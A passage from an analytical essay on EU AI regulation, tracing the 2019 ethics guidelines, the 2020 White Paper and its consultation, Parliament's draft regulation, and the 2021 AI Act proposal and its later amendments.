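Thomas Metzinger, one of only four ethicists in the group, criticised the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day they came out. As Ulnicane recounts, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also considered them the best in the world on the subject and praised their basis in European values. He objected mainly to the loss of "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. His examples were lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people on their behaviour. The final text lists such uses as "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger blamed industry and called the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies encourage debates about ethics to delay or prevent effective regulation.

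Ulnicane also describes the group as heavily dominated by industry. Metzinger took part in the work, so he is a good witness to what changed, but his explanation of why it changed is one participant's view. In the case of weapons, the experts stopped short of a prohibition, but the EU already had a firm position. Four months earlier, the European Commission had restated the EU's view that humans must keep control over decisions to use lethal force.

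The Commission welcomed the guidelines and does not seem to have answered Metzinger directly. The closest thing to a reply was the group's second report, published that June, which made 33 recommendations on policy and investment. One was to hold a dialogue with the people affected by AI to "define the red lines", which reopened the question without settling it. In April 2020 Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the Commission, in its White Paper, had largely ignored the experts' detailed recommendations, and that the ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

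A committee of advisers could not have banned anything. Firm prohibitions would, however, have given lawmakers something definite to accept or reject.

### From robots to AI

In 2017, Parliament's criteria for a smart robot included a physical body. The European Commission defined AI as systems that analyse their surroundings and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. This definition covered software such as search engines and face recognition as well as robots and driverless cars.

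The wider definition brought in different kinds of harm. Someone knocked over by a robot is an obvious victim and can claim compensation, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved. Liability law helps little there, while rules on testing, data and transparency might prevent the harm. The Commission did not yet propose such rules for AI in general, but the experts' seven requirements gave it a list of what the rules could cover.

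Liability became one subject among several, and the Commission left it to expert groups and the reports due in 2019. The change also moved the initiative from Parliament to the Commission and the national governments. Parliament did not have to approve the strategy, the plan or the guidelines, but it did have to vote on the EU spending programmes for the years after 2020.

### Ulnicane's reading

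Ulnicane gives more weight to the fear of falling behind than Nikolinakos's chapter plan does. She points out that concern about American and Asian technology has driven European research policy since the 1950s, and that Japan was the Asian rival before China. On this view, the 2018 investment targets continued that policy under a new name.

Ulnicane tests the documents against two theories of the EU's global influence. In one, "Normative Power Europe", the EU spreads its values, such as democracy and human rights. In the other, "Market Power Europe", its influence comes from the size of its single market and the rules for selling there. She finds both in the strategy, the plan and the guidelines. In the Coordinated Plan, for instance, the Commission wrote that leading on ethics could become "a competitive advantage for European businesses". She asks whether this turns ethics into a tool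 of business.

Nikolinakos covers investment in Part I and ethics in Part II, which can make them look like separate policies. Ulnicane's reading is more convincing here because ministers also joined the two. In February 2019, the Council of the European Union wanted ethics guidelines both to protect citizens' rights and to give European industry an advantage. Her two theories help less in deciding which motive was stronger, since she finds elements of both in nearly every document. Official texts show how institutions justified a policy, which may differ from why they adopted it.

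Ulnicane is wary of the language of competition. She cites the economist Paul Krugman, who argued in 1994 that countries do not compete as companies do, and that one country's gain need not be another's loss. She worries that talk of a race could draw money away from other needs and make international cooperation harder. EU bodies have kept using this language. When the European Court of Auditors presented its findings in 2024, Mihails Kozlovs, who led the audit, warned that the winner of the AI race might take everything.

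## How did the 2020 White Paper lead to the AI Act proposal?

In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission outlined a possible law on AI, with binding requirements for high-risk uses and checks before a system could go on sale. Three-quarters of those who answered its consultation wanted new or amended rules, and Parliament drafted its own regulation that October. In the AI Act proposal of April 2021, the Commission kept the main requirements and the checks, but replaced its test for high-risk AI with a list of uses and added a few bans.

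Nikolinakos makes the 2020 White Paper the turning point of his account, but the Commission was cautious at first. After reviewing existing law, it concluded only that "a new legislation specifically on AI may be needed".

### Excellence and trust

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has two halves. One, the "ecosystem of excellence", covers investment, research and skills, and largely continues the 2018 AI strategy. The Commission planned six groups of actions, including a revised Coordinated Plan by the end of 2020, a €100 million pilot fund for companies developing AI, and a programme to help public bodies buy AI systems.

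The White Paper's "ecosystem of trust" is the outline of a law. The Commission connected it to the paper's other half, the "ecosystem of excellence", by arguing that people's lack of trust was holding back the use of AI, so clear rules would help companies as well as citizens. Nikolinakos gives the ecosystem of excellence about 3 pages and the ecosystem of trust more than 50, though he covers investment at greater length in his sections on the two Coordinated Plans.

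### The gaps in existing law

EU rules on safety, consumer protection, privacy and discrimination already applied to AI. The European Commission found five weaknesses in them:

- Victims and authorities may be unable to prove a breach, because they cannot see how a system reached its decision.
- General product safety law does not cover services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold separately.
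- Safety law deals mainly with risks present when a product goes on sale, but updates and machine learning can create new ones later.
- The producer is responsible for a product's safety, but the rules become unclear if someone else adds AI afterwards.
- Some risks, such as cyberattacks or a lost connection, were not explicitly part of the law's idea of safety.

The delivery robot that learned to cut corners on the street is an example of a risk that appears only after the sale.

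The Commission also had feedback from more than 350 organisations that tested the expert group's assessment list in late 2019. The feedback indicated that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight.

Meanwhile, some member states were developing their own schemes. A German ethics commission had recommended five levels of regulation, from no rules for harmless systems to a complete ban for the most dangerous. Denmark had a prototype "data ethics seal", and Malta had a voluntary certification system. The Commission warned that companies could soon face different rules in each country, although none of these three schemes was yet a binding national law on AI.

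### The two-part test

The Commission wanted the new requirements to apply only to high-risk AI. An application would normally have to meet two criteria:

1. **A risky sector.** The law would contain a complete list of sectors where serious risks are likely. The Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts.
2. **A risky use.** The application's use within that sector must itself be likely to create significant risks, for example by affecting people's legal rights or by threatening injury or death.

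Two exceptions would count as high-risk in any sector. One was AI for recruitment and other decisions affecting workers' rights. The other was remote biometric identification, such as using face recognition to identify people in public places, and other intrusive surveillance.

The Commission's example of a low-risk use was software for scheduling hospital appointments. It meets the first criterion because healthcare is a risky sector, but it fails the second because a flaw in the software would normally cause inconvenience, not serious harm. The software might count as high-risk if the hospital also used it to decide which patients needed urgent treatment, since a mistake could be fatal.

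Suppose a clothing retailer uses software to rank job applicants. Retail was not among the suggested sectors, so the software would not meet the first criterion for high-risk AI, even if it systematically gave women lower scores. It would count as high-risk only because the Commission added an exception for recruitment, which covered an obvious risk that the test missed.

### Requirements, checks and labels

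The developer of the retailer's software would have to train it on data that represented women and men properly. The developer would also have to keep records of the data and training methods, and explain what the software could do and how accurate it was likely to be. The software would have to give reproducible results and resist manipulation.

The fifth general requirement, human oversight, could take several forms. A person might have to make any decision to reject a claim for social security benefits. Software might be allowed to reject a credit card application if a person could review the decision afterwards. A driverless car could have a stop button, or stop by itself when poor visibility made its sensors unreliable. The European Commission wanted to assign each duty to whoever could best control the risk, which might be the developer during design and the retailer once the software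 was in use.

Remote biometric identification would have its own additional requirements. Data protection law already restricted it heavily, and the Commission promised a public debate about which circumstances, if any, could justify it.

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer would need a "prior conformity assessment", of a kind the EU already used for many products. Assessors could test the system and examine its algorithms and training data. If the data were inadequate, the developer might have to retrain the system. A system that kept learning might need repeated assessments. Foreign companies selling in the EU would face the same checks.

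The company behind the appointment software could instead apply for a voluntary quality label. If it joined the scheme, it would have to meet the requirements.

### The consultation

The public consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from an electronics industry association, gives more than 1,250 replies, including separate position papers. The Commission later also gave a figure of just over 1,215. Both figures are about four times the number of responses to Parliament's 2017 consultation.

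Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI* reports that 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework, 33% thought existing law needed changes and 3% thought it was sufficient. The proposals on excellence were less controversial. According to AENEAS, 90% of respondents rated the action on skills as important or very important.

Respondents were more divided over the scope of the new requirements. 42.5% agreed that they should apply only to high-risk AI, but 30.6% had doubts. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the AI Act proposal, breaks down the answers. Among small and medium-sized companies, 51% favoured the limit and 21% opposed it. Most large companies also favoured it, but more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it. Some of them warned that it could create loopholes for AI classed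 as low-risk.

The Commission therefore had broad support for changing the law, at least among those who chose to reply. Its central idea of regulating only high-risk AI had less support. Companies, which would have to comply with the rules, liked it more than groups representing the public did.

### The options

On 23 July 2020 the Commission published an inception impact assessment, an early outline of what it might do. Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020) reports four options, ranging from the status quo to binding criteria for all AI applications. Under a "soft law" option, the EU would have encouraged industry to act but passed no law. Another option was legislation with mandatory requirements for all or certain types of AI. One version would have covered only a specific category, such as remote biometric identification.

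More than 130 comments followed. Keidanren, the Japanese business federation, supported the soft-law option. It argued that it was too early to define and regulate high-risk AI, and that rules without a clear basis could hold back European industry.

By April 2021 the European Commission had worked out five options in detail:

| Option | Main content |
|---|---|
| 1 | A voluntary labelling scheme |
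| 2 | Separate rules for particular sectors and uses |
| 3 | One law across all sectors, with binding requirements for high-risk AI |
| 3+ | Option 3, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI |
| 4 | One law with binding requirements for all AI |

The Commission chose option 3+. It argued in part that AI companies would also suffer without regulation. In March 2020, a market research firm predicted that sales of facial recognition would grow by 14.5% a year. By June, after claims that the technology was discriminatory, IBM had stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to the police. The Commission thought the same could happen to recruitment software or financial services.

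This is a good example of a backlash, but it concerns only one technology. The Commission also admitted that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce, because nobody was collecting it systematically. The Commission therefore had to rely partly on individual cases and expert opinion to judge which uses were dangerous.

### Parliament's draft regulation

Parliament made its own recommendations before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its legal affairs committee finished the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) on 8 October, with Ibán García del Blanco as rapporteur. The full Parliament adopted the resulting resolution on 20 October.

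The draft regulation covered AI, robotics and "related technologies". Nikolinakos discusses its obligations for high-risk technologies under headings that include safety, transparency, non-discrimination, gender equality, environmental sustainability and the right to redress. A high-risk system that passed a compliance assessment would receive a "European certificate of ethical compliance", and national supervisory authorities would oversee the rules.

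Members still wanted to require both a risky sector and a risky use, but with a longer list of sectors that included employment, education, finance and defence. The retailer's recruitment software would therefore have met both criteria without needing an exception.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2020) supported common rules on economic grounds, estimating that a common EU approach to AI ethics could add up to €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The figures come from an economic model comparing EU action with separate action by member states. They are an upper estimate of the benefit of having the same rules across the EU, and give little indication of how strict those rules should be.

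### What the AI Act proposal kept, changed and dropped

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The proposal kept the White Paper's plans for binding requirements on high-risk AI, assessments before sale and equal treatment of foreign companies.

The largest change was to the definition of high-risk AI. The European Commission dropped the sector criterion because "broad sectors are not really helpful" for finding dangerous uses. Software that manages documents for a court, for example, may be low-risk even though justice is a sensitive field. A safety component would be high-risk if the product containing it already needed an outside safety assessment. For other systems, the Commission drew up a list of specific uses, starting from 132 use cases collected by an international standards project. To decide what to list, it considered how severe the harm could be, whether people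 could avoid the system and whether its decisions could be reversed. The Commission could update the list within limits set by the law.

Recruitment software was on the list, so it no longer needed an exception. Ordinary appointment software stayed outside the high-risk rules, but if the hospital used a chatbot for bookings, patients would have to be told they were talking to a machine.

The Commission's list largely overlapped with Parliament's, though it omitted some uses that other EU laws covered or were about to cover, such as algorithmic trading and election campaigns. The Commission also excluded purely military AI. It rejected Parliament's definition of "related technologies" as too wide, because the definition could have included almost any technology that detects data.

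Unlike the White Paper, the proposal also contained bans. It prohibited social scoring by public authorities, some uses of remote biometric identification in public places, and AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. The Commission now wrote of setting "clear red-lines", as Metzinger had wanted the expert group to do. Autonomous weapons, one of his examples, still fell outside the proposal because of its military exclusion.

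Most of the expert group's seven ethical requirements became legal duties for high-risk systems:

| Ethical requirement, 2019 | Closest duty in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality and governance, alongside existing privacy law |
| Transparency | Information about how the system works and its limits |
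| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate duty |
| Accountability | Technical documentation, records and conformity assessment |

The missing duty on societal and environmental well-being helps to explain the question mark in Nikolinakos's heading on those impacts.

The proposal also changed how AI systems would be checked. AI in products such as medical devices would still go through an outside assessment, but developers of most other high-risk systems, including recruitment software, would assess the systems themselves and register them in an EU database. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung criticise this self-assessment in *The European Union's AI Act*, and add that the proposal gave no rights to the people affected. A job applicant rejected by a biased system would therefore have had to rely on the authorities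 or on other laws to address the bias. Parliament's draft, by contrast, had included a right to redress.

The Commission also dropped the voluntary label in favour of codes of conduct, and did not adopt Parliament's proposed certificate. It published the revised Coordinated Plan with the proposal, about four months later than intended. Nikolinakos's chapter on the plan covers its four policy objectives under the title "Boosting Excellence in AI". The White Paper's half on excellence was thus carried forward in the plan, and only its half on trust in a document meant to become law.

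### Why did the Commission turn to binding law?

Nikolinakos discusses the documents one by one, which works well for tracing the content of the proposal because the same requirements appear in the ethics guidelines, the White Paper and the draft law. This approach is less useful for finding out why the Commission decided to legislate, because official documents usually present a decision as the next logical step.

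One explanation is political leadership. In July 2019, seven months before the White Paper and before she took office, Ursula von der Leyen publicly promised to "put forward legislation" on the human and ethical implications of AI. This timing suggests that the consultation and the impact assessments influenced the form of the law more than the decision to have one.

Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission President, but the Commission did not propose it until April 2021. Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a news item for the European law journal *eucrim*, writes that von der Leyen started the debate on human and ethical AI in those 100 days. When the Commission recalled her plan for a "coordinated European approach" in the White Paper, it left out the word "legislation". Her promise does not explain what had persuaded her that legislation was necessary.

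Smuha and Yeung describe growing public anxiety about technology after 2015, particularly over Cambridge Analytica, a company accused of using personal data to manipulate voters. Technology companies responded with voluntary ethics codes. According to Smuha and Yeung, the Commission still resisted new laws in 2018, partly because the GDPR had only just taken effect and calling it out of date would have been awkward. In June 2019, the expert group recommended new legal safeguards and a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks. Von der Leyen made her promise a few weeks later.

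Smuha coordinated the expert group until July 2019 and Yeung was a member, so they know its work at first hand but also have a reason to think it mattered. They acknowledge that "we will never know" whether its recommendations prompted von der Leyen's promise, but they show that the group asked for binding rules before she did. They also show that the Commission followed the group's advice selectively, because its White Paper ignored the advice about unacceptable risks.

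Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, adds pressure from civil society groups, which wanted mandatory rules, and from some companies, which wanted legal certainty. She mentions both in a short introduction to the Act and does not try to measure their influence. The consultation offers some support, since 40% of small and medium-sized companies saw a need for new legislation, but they answered after the White Paper had appeared. Smuha also cites the fear that national governments would pass conflicting laws. The Commission had early signs of this in the German, Danish and Maltese schemes, and the argument could appeal both to people worried about AI and to companies selling it.

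These explanations fit together reasonably well. Public pressure and the limits of voluntary ethics made legislation attractive, and von der Leyen's promise put it on the Commission's agenda. The expert group's work then supplied much of the proposal's content.

### The law since 2021

Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in spring 2024. It entered into force on 1 August, and most of its provisions were due to apply two years later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and the Council of the European Union (2026) cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the National Law Review, the amended law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028.
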